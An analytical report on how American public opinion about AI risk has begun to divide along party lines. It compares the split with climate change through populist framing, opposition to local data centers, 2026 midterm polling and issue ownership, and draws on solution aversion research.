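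In September 2026, conservative outlets gave very different accounts of Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic and was warning about the dangers of AI. Fox's Bret Baier interviewed Coxon, who called AI possibly the most dangerous technology humanity had ever created. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses* dismissed him as a junior employee who had joined Anthropic intending to quit, and complained that other outlets had not mentioned how briefly he worked there.

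Other conservative writers reject both extremes. In The Blaze, Poulos argues against treating AI as either a scapegoat for the country's problems or a savior.

### What to look for in opinion on AI

If partisan media divide the public over AI, the views of Republicans who use right-leaning outlets should diverge from those of other Republicans once those outlets take a consistent position. A fact brief by Taylor describes a possible precedent. In a Yale study, how often people watched Fox News significantly predicted whether they supported the Green New Deal, the climate program that Democrats proposed in 2019. But this is another correlation, and Republicans who already disliked the program's sponsors may have watched more Fox.

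No published poll appears to break down opinion on AI risk by news source. The closest substitute is Fox's April poll, in which 53% of Republicans and 57% of those who identified as MAGA had a favorable view of AI. If MAGA supporters were 60% of Republicans, about 47% of other Republicans had a favorable view. That 10-point difference could easily be chance in a poll of 1,001 voters, and supporting MAGA is not the same as watching Fox. In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found the widest divides by gender and age.

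Republican concern fell mainly between the summers of 2023 and 2025. If coverage caused the fall, right-leaning outlets should have become friendlier to AI during that period. This is also impossible to check, because the articles Allaham and his colleagues collected end in October 2024 and the published results do not show how the tone changed from year to year. Conservative outlets were still disagreeing about AI in September 2026, so the lack of a visible split among Republicans would not yet count against this driver.

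Researchers could reuse the channel-number method, but they would need a very large survey. With 5,000 respondents, about as many as in Pew's 2025 survey on AI, the standard error would be roughly 0.036 of a step, larger than the 0.034 effect of Fox's channel number on climate concern. With 60,000, about as many as in the election survey's biggest years, it would be roughly 0.010, small enough to detect an effect of that size.

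The method may work less well now, because people who stream television don't flip through numbered channels. Researchers could instead pay a random group of Fox viewers to watch another channel for a few weeks, then ask them and the remaining Fox viewers about AI. They would also need to record what each channel broadcast in those weeks, including whether politicians or hosts argued for or against AI.

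## Populist framing

Conservative commentators disagree about AI partly because they disagree about which elite to blame. Some blame the billionaires who build the technology, and others blame the activists and officials who want to restrain it. On climate change, right-wing populists agreed about which elite to blame. In their account, scientists, United Nations negotiators and wealthy urban liberals wanted ordinary people to pay more for fuel and electricity.

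### How populism fed doubt about climate change

Populists see ordinary people as opposed to a corrupt elite and believe politics should carry out the people's will. These ideas imply little about taxes or immigration, so populists on the left and right take the rest of their program from other ideologies.

Lockwood (2018), in *Right wing populism and the climate change agenda*, compares two explanations for right-wing populists' hostility to climate policy. The first, economic explanation is that these movements attract people who have lost out to globalization and automation, and that limits on carbon threaten jobs in mining and heavy industry. Lockwood finds this unconvincing because coal mining employs at most 0.5% of workers even in Poland and Australia, and populist parties also oppose climate policy in countries with no significant coal or oil. Trump's supporters in 2016 had higher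 average household incomes than Hillary Clinton's.

Lockwood prefers an explanation based on ideas. Climate policy comes from distant scientific panels and international negotiations that few voters can follow. To nationalists who already resent liberal, internationally minded elites, it looks like another elite project, backed by scientists and environmentalists as special interests. He calls climate change "collateral damage" because the populists' main targets are immigration and, in Europe, the European Union.

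Lockwood's American evidence is the Tea Party, the populist movement that emerged in 2009. Two studies he cites found its supporters more doubtful about climate change than other Republicans, after adjusting for other differences. But he dates the growing divide between Republican and Democratic voters to the late 1990s, so the Tea Party came too late to have started it.

Populist parties may also attract people who already doubt climate change. *Diverging Beliefs on Climate Change and Climate Policy* (Knollenborg and Sommer, 2023) followed German voters over time and found that those who switched to the AfD, a right-wing populist party, hardly changed their views on climate when they switched.

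### Populist attitudes and party

Lockwood was writing about a combination of populism and nationalism. To find out what populism does by itself, researchers ask people how far they agree with statements about the people and the elite, then compare the answers with their views on climate. A simple equation shows what they are looking for:

concern = a + b × side + c × populism + d × (side × populism)

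Here "side" is −1 for someone on the left and 1 for someone on the right. The number b is the effect of being on one side or the other, c is the effect of populism on everyone, and d measures how much populism's effect differs between the sides.

Huber (2020), in *The role of populist attitudes in explaining climate change skepticism*, analyzed survey answers from about 4,100 people in Britain, where the parties were less divided over climate than in the United States. People with strong populist attitudes were less likely to believe that humans cause climate change, and this was about equally true on the left and the right. Left-right position was the stronger predictor, but populist attitudes had a substantial effect of their own.

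*Political populism, responsiveness, and public support for climate mitigation* (Huber, Fesenfeld and Bernauer, 2020) surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2018 and found a different pattern. Populism had only a modest effect overall, but populist Democrats were more concerned about climate change than other Democrats, while populist Republicans were less concerned than other Republicans, so c was small and d was negative. Subtracting a Republican's concern from a Democrat's gives −2 × (b + d × populism), so when b and d are both negative, the gap between the parties is widest among the most populist people.

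In an experiment within the same survey, some people read that political elites served themselves and ignored citizens, others read that elites cared about citizens' needs, and a control group read neither. Blaming the elite did not reduce support for climate policy. Telling people that leaders were listening to them about climate raised concern and support slightly, by 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers deliberately kept left-wing and right-wing content out of the messages, and they warn that a real speech by Trump might have more effect. Still, the result suggests that attacking an elite does little unless people can also tell from the attack which side they are on.

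If populism works as it did in Britain, and people regard technology companies as the elite, populists in both parties should be more worried about AI than their fellow partisans. If it works as it did in the United States, populist Democrats should be the most worried and populist Republicans the least. A survey that measured both populist attitudes and worry about AI could distinguish between these possibilities.

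Huber, Greussing and Eberl, in *From Populism to Climate Scepticism*, argue that populism leads to doubt about climate change through distrust of scientists and political institutions. The effect of distrust on views about AI is less clear. People who distrust the government may oppose giving it power over AI, but people who distrust large companies have an obvious reason to worry about what those companies are building.

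### Populists against the AI companies

Anyone who wants to blame an elite for AI can name the few very rich men who own the companies, many of whom appeared with Trump at his second inauguration. Left-wing populists usually attack business leaders and the politicians who serve them, while right-wing populists attack liberals with international loyalties. AI executives from San Francisco can fit either description.

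Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*, accuses Silicon Valley of "techno-feudalism", a system in which ordinary people depend on a handful of technology owners. In 2025 he warned that AI would destroy the entry-level office jobs that people in their twenties build careers on. He has also complained that opening a nail salon in Washington involves more rules than developing AI, which he considers the most dangerous technology in history. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support for it.

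Senator Josh Hawley's objection is more religious and moral. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he argued that AI's developers were guided by transhumanism, the belief that technology should take people beyond their natural limits. He said the ideology worked against the liberty and worth of working people and gave more power to a rich elite. Hawley also accuses AI companies of taking Americans' books and personal data to train their models, and wants people to be able to sue over it.

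Bernie Sanders is mainly concerned with who will own the gains from AI. In October 2025, his staff on a Senate committee published a report that blamed "Big Tech oligarchs" and estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The estimate is weak because it relied on ChatGPT to judge which jobs machines could do. Sanders wants a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. He has said that a halt to data center construction would give democracy time to catch up with the technology. He also worries that people could lose control of AI.

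Critics of the tech industry who would disagree about most other subjects describe the elite in nearly the same terms. Brendan Steinhauser, who ran a Republican senator's campaign in 2014 and now leads an AI safety group, said after the November 2026 election that data centers had come to represent corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs" (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), written for the left-wing site The Intercept, says that voters fought back against "tech oligarchs".

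### Populists against the AI safety movement

Opponents of regulation also make a populist argument. In their version, the elite consists of safety researchers, the wealthy donors who fund them, officials who want more power, and large companies that want less competition. The people are start-up founders, workers and users who would benefit from cheap AI.

In his 2023 essay on AI, Marc Andreessen compared people who warn about AI to the supporters of Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was a social evil, while "bootleggers" supported the ban because it let them sell liquor at high prices. Andreessen argued that some people who warn about AI are sincere and that others are executives hoping for rules that will keep out rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks, who was then advising Trump on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would hurt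 start-ups.

A related argument is about distant government. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) says local communities should decide whether to accept data centers, but it objects to Sanders's proposed national ban as federal interference in local land use. It also warns that a law passed in California or New York could in practice govern AI throughout the country. Conservatives who disliked climate rules from Washington and the United Nations may find this persuasive, but they could make the same complaint about federal preemption of state AI laws.

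So far this argument has had unconvincing advocates. Climate populists could claim to protect a truck driver from a tax on diesel, whereas Andreessen is a billionaire defending his own investments. Trump has also attacked the people a populist would normally defend. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that he accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty. He also said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have a data center, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an essay by survey researchers.

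### Data centers as a test

Voters can oppose data centers locally. These are large, noisy buildings full of computers that use a great deal of electricity and often water, and distant companies own most of them. If populism is keeping Republicans wary of AI, it should be easiest to see in how they respond to data centers.

Opposition to local data centers grew quickly in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reports that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area in a survey ending in March and 61% in one ending in July. Polling for the news site Heatmap found 51% opposed in February and about 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The share who would strongly support one fell from 13% to 4% in a year.

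The table shows opposition by party. The Politico figures, from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), are for people who voted for Harris or Trump in 2024.

| Answer | Survey | Dates in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Oppose a data center within 3 miles | Politico/Public First | July | 53% | 33% | 20 |
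| Oppose data centers in their community | Talking Points Memo essay | August | 76% | 52% | 24 |

Most Republicans opposed local data centers in two of the three surveys. The Politico poll found much less opposition in both parties, perhaps because it offered different answer choices or because three miles sounds farther away than "your area". In Heatmap's poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and 75 among Democrats. If few people were undecided, the share opposed was about 16 points higher among Democrats.

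The partisan gap on data centers is at least twice Pew's 7-point gap on concern about AI in daily life, and it approaches the gaps that YouGov and AP-NORC found in September on serious risks and the speed of development, so it is not unusually small. Data centers stand out because so many Republicans are on the same side as most Democrats.

The partisan gap is even wider on whether data centers are good for the country. The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) reports that in an Economist/YouGov poll at the end of May, Harris voters were more likely to call them bad than good by 46 points, and Trump voters by only 10. Many Republicans apparently accept data centers as long as they aren't built near their own homes.

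National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in 10 states in November, and voters backed new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Rather than banning data centers, many measures capped a center's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and others paused construction for a limited period, such as 180 days. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that the one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

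About half of the measures were in Ohio, where the cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. Support that high almost certainly required Republican votes. Even if Democrats had cast half the ballots in Urbana and all of them had supported the ban, just over half of the other voters would have had to support it too. But places that put a data center measure on the ballot usually have an active local campaign, so their results do not measure national opinion.

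In a national exit poll, 76% of voters told NBC News that they would oppose a new data center in their community, Nazzaro and Frazin report. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls with large majorities against one in every state with a closely fought Senate race. In the states for which it gave details, urban, suburban and rural voters were all opposed. Most Republicans were too, although CBS did not give a percentage, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

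### Whether opposition to data centers is worry about AI

A family may object to a data center because it fears AI or because it fears a higher electric bill, so its objection alone doesn't show concern about AI. Several of Europe's right-wing populist parties doubt global warming but are strongly attached to the national countryside, and some of them hate wind turbines for that reason. People can likewise oppose a data center to protect the landscape without believing that AI is a global danger.

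People mostly cite local effects to explain their opposition. In the August survey described in Talking Points Memo, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* cites a Gallup poll in which half of those concerned about data centers in their area mentioned the drain on resources, including 18% who mentioned water.

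In a November 2025 survey described by Harvard's Salata Institute, Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 people about a data center, a petrochemical facility, a car factory and a warehouse. He concluded that Americans judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. But most of the rise in opposition to data centers came after the survey, and their local effects did not change enough in the following months to explain it.

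Attitudes toward AI seem to be linked to attitudes toward data centers. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. The influence could run either way, since a dispute over a local data center might turn people against AI.

*Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, helps explain opposition to data centers by comparing support for different uses. ITIF and Public First (the polling company, not the political network of the same name) surveyed 2,007 adults in August. A majority supported building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but support dropped and opposition rose when the purpose was training AI models. Some people may have assumed that AI data centers use more power. But offices for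 an AI laboratory were also less popular than data centers for banking, even though people generally liked offices, and offices use much less power and water than data centers.

In Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of adults under 30 opposed local data centers, compared with 57% of those 65 and over. One would expect the reverse, because homeowners tend to be older and probably care more about what gets built nearby. Young adults were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country.

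Opposition to data centers is therefore partly opposition to AI, but far more people oppose the centers than fear the technology itself, especially among Republicans. In the summer, 54% of Republicans opposed local data centers, while in September only 29% told YouGov that AI's risks were very serious. If the two polls had questioned the same people, at least 25% of Republicans would have opposed local data centers without considering AI's risks very serious.

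### Whether populism has slowed sorting

Populist opposition has made it harder for Republican politicians to follow Trump on AI. Governor Greg Abbott had said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Ken Paxton, the state's Republican Senate candidate, also changed his position. The party's Senate campaign committee warned that data centers were an "anchor" around the neck of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Republican politicians rarely faced such pressure from their own voters to support climate policy.

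Populist framing has not stopped the parties from diverging on data centers. Support for data centers fell in both parties between January and July, but it fell most among Democrats, according to Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026). For populism to slow sorting on this issue, Republican opposition would have had to grow about as fast as Democratic opposition.

The timing also provides little evidence that populist framing drives concern about AI. Republican concern fell mostly before June 2025, when Bannon was already attacking technology billionaires. The decline then nearly stopped as opposition to data centers spread. Populism may have helped to halt it, but most Republicans who follow Trump's cues could also have already changed their minds. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Democratic candidates took up the issue about a year before the midterms, but Democrats' concern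 had already started to rise by then. Populist campaigning by Democrats probably reinforced that rise more than it caused it.

Only Democrats clearly benefited at the polls. Abbott, Paxton and Husted all lost. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long periods of Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The August survey also found that opponents of data centers were more likely to favor Democratic candidates, even after the researchers adjusted for party and ideology. But Democrats did well generally that year, and fewer than 1% of voters in an October New York Times/Siena poll called AI and data centers the most important issue in their vote for Congress, the Cato Institute notes.

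The Republicans who changed their position did so late, while Trump was still promoting data center construction, so their defeats do not show that a Republican who had opposed the industry from the start would also have lost. Voters who dislike AI companies have no particular reason to prefer Democrats if both candidates oppose the data center. But in most 2026 races, Trump's position made it hard for a Republican to run against data centers.

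## Which party owns the issue

Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won several governorships in November 2026. Victories like these could lead voters to see AI as a Democratic issue, just as many saw the environment as one before they had heard of global warming. Voters had not come to see AI that way by election day, when 43% of those in the exit poll trusted neither party on it.

### What it means to own an issue

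The political scientist John Petrocik set out the theory of issue ownership in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study* (1996). Most voters can't compare the parties' detailed policies, so they rely on each party's reputation for "handling" a problem. A party earns that reputation by paying attention to the problem for many years, usually because its supporters care about it. Candidates then try to make the election about the issues their own party owns. Petrocik also described a short-term "lease" on an issue, which a party gains when the other party's president handles that issue badly.

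In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Patrick Egan looked for the source of parties' lasting reputations on particular issues. He studied goals that nearly everyone shares, such as less crime and a cleaner environment. He found that when a party was in power, it gave the issues it owned higher priority by passing laws and spending money on them. Its policies on those issues were not generally more popular than the other party's, nor did they generally achieve better results. Egan also found that politicians paid less attention to public opinion on the issues their party owned.

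A party can own an issue without the public dividing over whether the problem exists. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which Americans were more likely to agree with Democrats than with Republicans on environmental policy, by 14 points. Democrats also led by 14 points on healthcare, and Republicans led by 14 on crime, though people in both parties accept that illness and crime exist.

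Issue ownership can encourage doubt about how serious a problem is. A party that loses votes whenever an issue is in the news has a reason to call the problem exaggerated, and its supporters hear most of the warnings from politicians they distrust. That claim is easier to make about a danger that lies mostly in the future, as climate change did in the 1990s and the worst AI risks do now.

### Al Gore and climate change

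Egan's analysis of decades of polls puts the environment among the issues Democrats owned, so climate change entered politics as part of an issue on which they already had the better reputation. Republicans once competed on the environment too. Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and George H. W. Bush promised in 1988 to be "the environmental president".

Al Gore made the connection between the Democratic Party and climate change more obvious. He published *Earth in the Balance*, a book on the environment, in 1992, and George H. W. Bush mocked him as "Ozone Man" in that year's presidential campaign. As vice president, Gore flew to Kyoto in December 1997 to support the treaty negotiations. He ran for president in 2000, released the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. A Republican who knew nothing else about climate policy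 might well have known that Gore supported it, as Bob Inglis did.

The partisan divide on climate began before the 2006 release of *An Inconvenient Truth*, the film that people who blame Gore for the divide often cite. Strong partisans had moved apart by the end of 1997, and Gallup's polls already showed a clear partisan gap on the causes of warming in 2001. About a third of the widening that Guber measured between 1990 and 2010 had happened by 2000.

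Gore himself could still have contributed to the divide, since he was one of the Kyoto treaty's main advocates in 1997. His film could also have deepened it, since the wider split among party supporters began in the mid-2000s. But other events around that time could have contributed too, such as George W. Bush's rejection of the treaty in 2001, which showed Republicans their own president's position.

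Gore's influence is hard to separate from that of other Democrats. Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic cues in the news predicted skepticism, but their result concerns party leaders in general. Caldwell and his colleagues found that climate opinion also became more partisan in other English-speaking countries, where Gore led no party, which is some evidence against giving him too much credit or blame. Politicians in those countries may have played a similar role, or the causes may have had little to do with any one person. Gore probably made it easier for Americans to see climate change as a Democratic issue, but there is no good evidence that the parties would have stayed close on it without him.

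### Whom voters trust on AI

Four pollsters asked in 2026 which party was better on AI. The NBC News figures in the table come from The Washington Times (2026) and the Fox News figures from Balara. The New York Times/Siena result comes from Rothschild's Axios article, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). AP-NORC's figures are from the same September poll that found a 22-point partisan gap on the speed of AI development.

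| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it asked | Democrats | Republicans | Neither | Both, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Feb. 27–Mar. 3 | Which party is better on AI | 19% | 20% | 33% | 24% |
| Fox News | Apr. 17–20 | Which party would handle AI better | 51% | 46% | Not reported | Not reported |
| New York Times/Siena | September | Which party they trust more to handle AI | 40% | 42% | Not reported | Not reported |
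| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | Which party they trust on AI | 23% | 21% | 39% | Nearly 20% |

Neither party had a clear lead in any of the polls. The largest lead, the Democrats' 5 points in the Fox poll, is within the margin of error for a lead. That margin is about ±6 points, compared with ±3 for a single percentage, because a voter who moves from one party to the other changes both figures.

The polls' results differ greatly depending on whether people could easily avoid choosing a party. In the Fox poll, 97% picked one, compared with 39% in the NBC poll and 44% in AP-NORC's. The Fox poll alone would suggest that a majority of voters trusted Democrats on AI, but fewer than a quarter of adults said so in AP-NORC's poll.

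Offering "neither" as an answer hardly changes the balance between the parties. Among people who picked a party, 49% chose Democrats in the NBC and New York Times/Siena polls, 52% in AP-NORC's and 53% in Fox's. So people without a preference between the parties on AI seem to split about evenly when a pollster pushes them to choose.

Many respondents probably just name their own party. In the Fox poll, 84% of Republicans chose Republicans and 13% chose Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 said neither was, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of the difference may arise because Fox sampled registered voters and AP-NORC sampled all adults. Still, a forced choice on AI seems to measure party loyalty more than the parties' reputations on the issue.

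The Pew Research Center's July survey suggests that general fatigue with both parties doesn't fully explain why many Americans side with neither on AI. On AI policy, 51% of adults agreed with neither party, compared with 33% on the budget deficit and at most 27% on economic policy, where 37% agreed with Democrats and 36% with Republicans. Many were still worried about AI, with 49% very concerned about its role in the economy.

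Parties have much larger leads on the issues they own. Early in 2026, a Fox News poll found Democrats ahead by 21 points on healthcare and Republicans ahead by 15 on border security. The Democrats' 5-point lead on AI a few months later was no bigger than the Republican lead on immigration in the Fox News poll. The parties' standing on immigration has since shifted, and by September Democrats led on the issue by 7 points in the New York Times/Siena poll.

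That September poll fits particularly poorly with the idea that Democrats were taking ownership of AI as an issue. Democrats led by 7 to 10 points on the economy, the cost of living and the deficit but trailed by 2 on AI, the only issue on which Republicans were ahead. If voters had given Democrats the same advantage on AI as on the other issues, Democrats would have led by about 8 points. Voters aged 18 to 29 preferred Democrats on AI by 32 points, but those aged 45 to 64 preferred Republicans by 15.

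Part of the explanation may be that "handling AI" can mean restraining it or using it to get ahead. In AP-NORC's poll, Republicans put more weight than Democrats on growing the economy and competing with China, while Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm. Someone who trusts Republicans on AI might trust them to beat China and have no opinion about who would make the technology safer. None of the four questions distinguishes between these meanings, and Democrats might have a larger lead on a question about "reducing the dangers of AI."

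Petrocik's idea of a lease doesn't fit well either. Trump's poor ratings on AI should have helped Democrats, but only 23% of adults in AP-NORC's poll trusted them on the issue. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who was interviewed, was frustrated that Trump opposed regulating AI but did not think Democrats would do better. She wanted to see action before she believed anyone.

Issue ownership can't explain the partisan gap on AI risk in 2026. In September, Democrats were more worried than Republicans by more than 20 points on some questions, even though neither party had a clear advantage on AI. On climate change, by contrast, Democrats had the better reputation before opinion divided.

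### The AI vote in the exit poll

In the November exit poll, voters who called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote backed Democrats for the House by 66% to 31%. CBS News found that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

A 35-point lead does not establish that a party owns the issue, because a lead would appear even if AI had not changed a single vote. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans told NBC News that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans all voted for their own party, the voters who gave that answer would favor Democrats 65 to 39.

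1. Of the Democrats, 65 call AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.
2. Of the Republicans, 39 do.
3. Together they make up 104 voters, of whom 62.5% voted for Democrats and 37.5% for Republicans.

In this example, Democrats would win these voters by 25 points simply because more Democrats cared about the subject. The real lead was 35 points (66 to 31), but it covers only people who chose "crucial", the stronger answer. That result would require Democrats to have been slightly more than twice as likely as Republicans to choose it, which is plausible. The example also leaves out independents, and CBS News (2026) reports that the electorate was slightly more Democratic than in the previous two elections.

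A voter's choice of party may also shape which issues the voter cites. Someone who had already decided to oppose Republicans because of prices could hear a Democratic candidate attack data centers and then list them as another reason. CBS News concluded that economic issues hurt Republicans in 2026, after helping Trump win in 2024. Calling the issue "crucial" also does not show opposition to data centers, since someone who hoped for a new one could give the same answer.

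Better evidence would come from comparing 2024 Trump voters with similar views on the economy. If those who called AI crucial switched to Democrats much more often than the others, AI probably won Democrats some votes. Even that would not establish lasting ownership of the issue, because a voter can vote against one Republican for supporting a data center without trusting Democrats on AI in general.

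Democrats may have a stronger claim to data centers. A Hart Research exit poll gave them a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That is as large as their lead on healthcare in Fox's poll. But Climate Power, which released the poll, campaigns for climate action and has an interest in persuading Democrats that the issue wins elections. Voters in closely fought races had also just seen months of campaigning, some of it by candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who made data centers central to their message.

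So Democrats may be coming to own the local dispute over electricity and land, while neither party owns AI itself. In the exit poll, 43% of voters trusted neither party on AI, close to the 39% AP-NORC found in September. The questions and the people surveyed differed, so the small increase isn't meaningful, but there is no sign that the campaign's advertisements and speeches settled the matter.

### What Democrats plan to do with Congress

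Democrats won the House and the Senate and will take control in January 2027. If Egan is right that parties come to own issues by prioritizing them in government, this will be their first real chance to own AI. For the previous two years, they could criticize Trump's policy but could not schedule a hearing or bring a bill to a vote.

Democrats had already begun to talk about AI more urgently. On September 13, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said lawmakers needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). Two days later, Rothschild said the party lacked a unified plan.

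AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that after the election, lawmakers and their aides promised many bills on AI and data centers. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* lists three main goals: protecting households from higher electricity bills, requiring independent safety assessments of advanced AI models, and making companies legally responsible for harm their products cause. Chuck Schumer, who expects to become Senate majority leader, named electricity costs as a priority, so the leadership may put the most effort into the goal least related to AI's dangers.

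Other Democrats have concentrated on safety. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reporting, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful for a person. The bill would leave state laws in place. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.

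Some Democrats want to go much further than setting standards. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said the party's first order of business should be to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to lead the House Science Committee, instead promised rules that would not undermine innovation. With members' proposals ranging from standards to a ban, the party could own AI in the sense that voters think it cares most about the issue, but voters would find it harder to say what the party stands for.

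Most of these bills are unlikely to become law soon. They generally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. He recently wrote that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Oversight is easier because committees can hold hearings and demand documents without his signature. House Democrats have asked five leading AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, and Casar wants the companies' executives to testify under oath.

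Democrats might gain more ownership of the issue from failed bills than from successful ones. If Trump vetoed a popular safety bill, voters would see a clear difference between the parties, and Republicans in Congress would have to side with him or against him. A law that passed with votes from both parties would let both claim credit. According to the National Law Review, bipartisan measures, such as children's online safety and limits on chip exports, have the best chance of passing, and some Republicans, including Hawley, have their own proposals to hold AI companies liable.

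Either party could still come to own AI as an issue, but not early, as Democrats did with the environment before 1997, because opinion has already started to sort by party. The clearest sign of Democratic ownership would be a fall in the share of Americans who trust neither party, with independents as well as Democrats moving toward the Democratic Party. If only Democrats changed their answer, the poll would mostly reflect the existing partisan divide. The Democratic Party also starts from a weak position, since just over half of voters in the CBS exit poll viewed it unfavorably on the day it won Congress.

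## Disagreement over remedies

Democrats' proposals for AI range from safety audits to a ban on superintelligence. People in both parties can worry about a danger without having much to disagree about until politicians propose a remedy. People may then disagree about what the remedy costs and who should be in charge of it, and eventually about whether the danger is real.

### How a remedy can change belief in a problem

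Solution aversion is doubting a problem because one dislikes the remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested for it in *Solution Aversion* with four studies, three on the environment and one on crime.

In the main climate experiment in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy to deal with the warming. For some, the policy was government regulation, such as a carbon tax. For others, it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' beliefs were the same whichever policy they read about.

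Liberals reacted in a similar way on crime. When the proposed remedy for violent home break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If about 40 Republicans read each version of the climate policy, the 33-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true effect could be as small as 13 points. Republicans may also have inferred from the carbon tax which party was behind the proposal, in which case some of the effect came from their reaction to that party rather than from dislike of the tax.

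Climate change was already partisan in 2014, so Campbell and Kay could not tell whether a remedy can divide people who start out in agreement. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four experiments on issues that liberals and conservatives had viewed similarly. When they paired an issue with a liberal or conservative remedy, the two sides began to differ over how important or concerning it was. People who disliked the remedy played the problem down, and people who liked it exaggerated the problem, which Kafka and colleagues call solution attraction. Part of the effect came from the belief that one party can gain only if the other loses.

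Solution attraction matters for AI because Democrats account for half of the recent change in answers to Pew's yearly question. If voters came to associate AI risk with government regulation, that association could make Democrats more worried and Republicans less worried.

### Why early AI laws had support from both parties

State legislatures considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, and some passed with strong support from both parties. To find out why, the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff surveyed state legislators and studied four laws in detail for *How New Issues Become Polarized*.

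A survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. The table shows some of the answers.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% | 29 |
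| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |

Legislators in both parties worried about AI in general, and 96% of the sample wanted someone to manage it carefully. They disagreed about how formal the rules should be. They also disagreed about the risks of AI in policing and the military, where the parties already had opposing positions.

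The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error for a partisan gap is as much as 18 points. The three large gaps in the table exceed that. The small ones could reflect either agreement or a moderate difference that the survey was too small to detect. Legislators who answer an email about AI policy are also probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

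The researchers identify four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which existing policy area they link it to, and who takes part in the debate.

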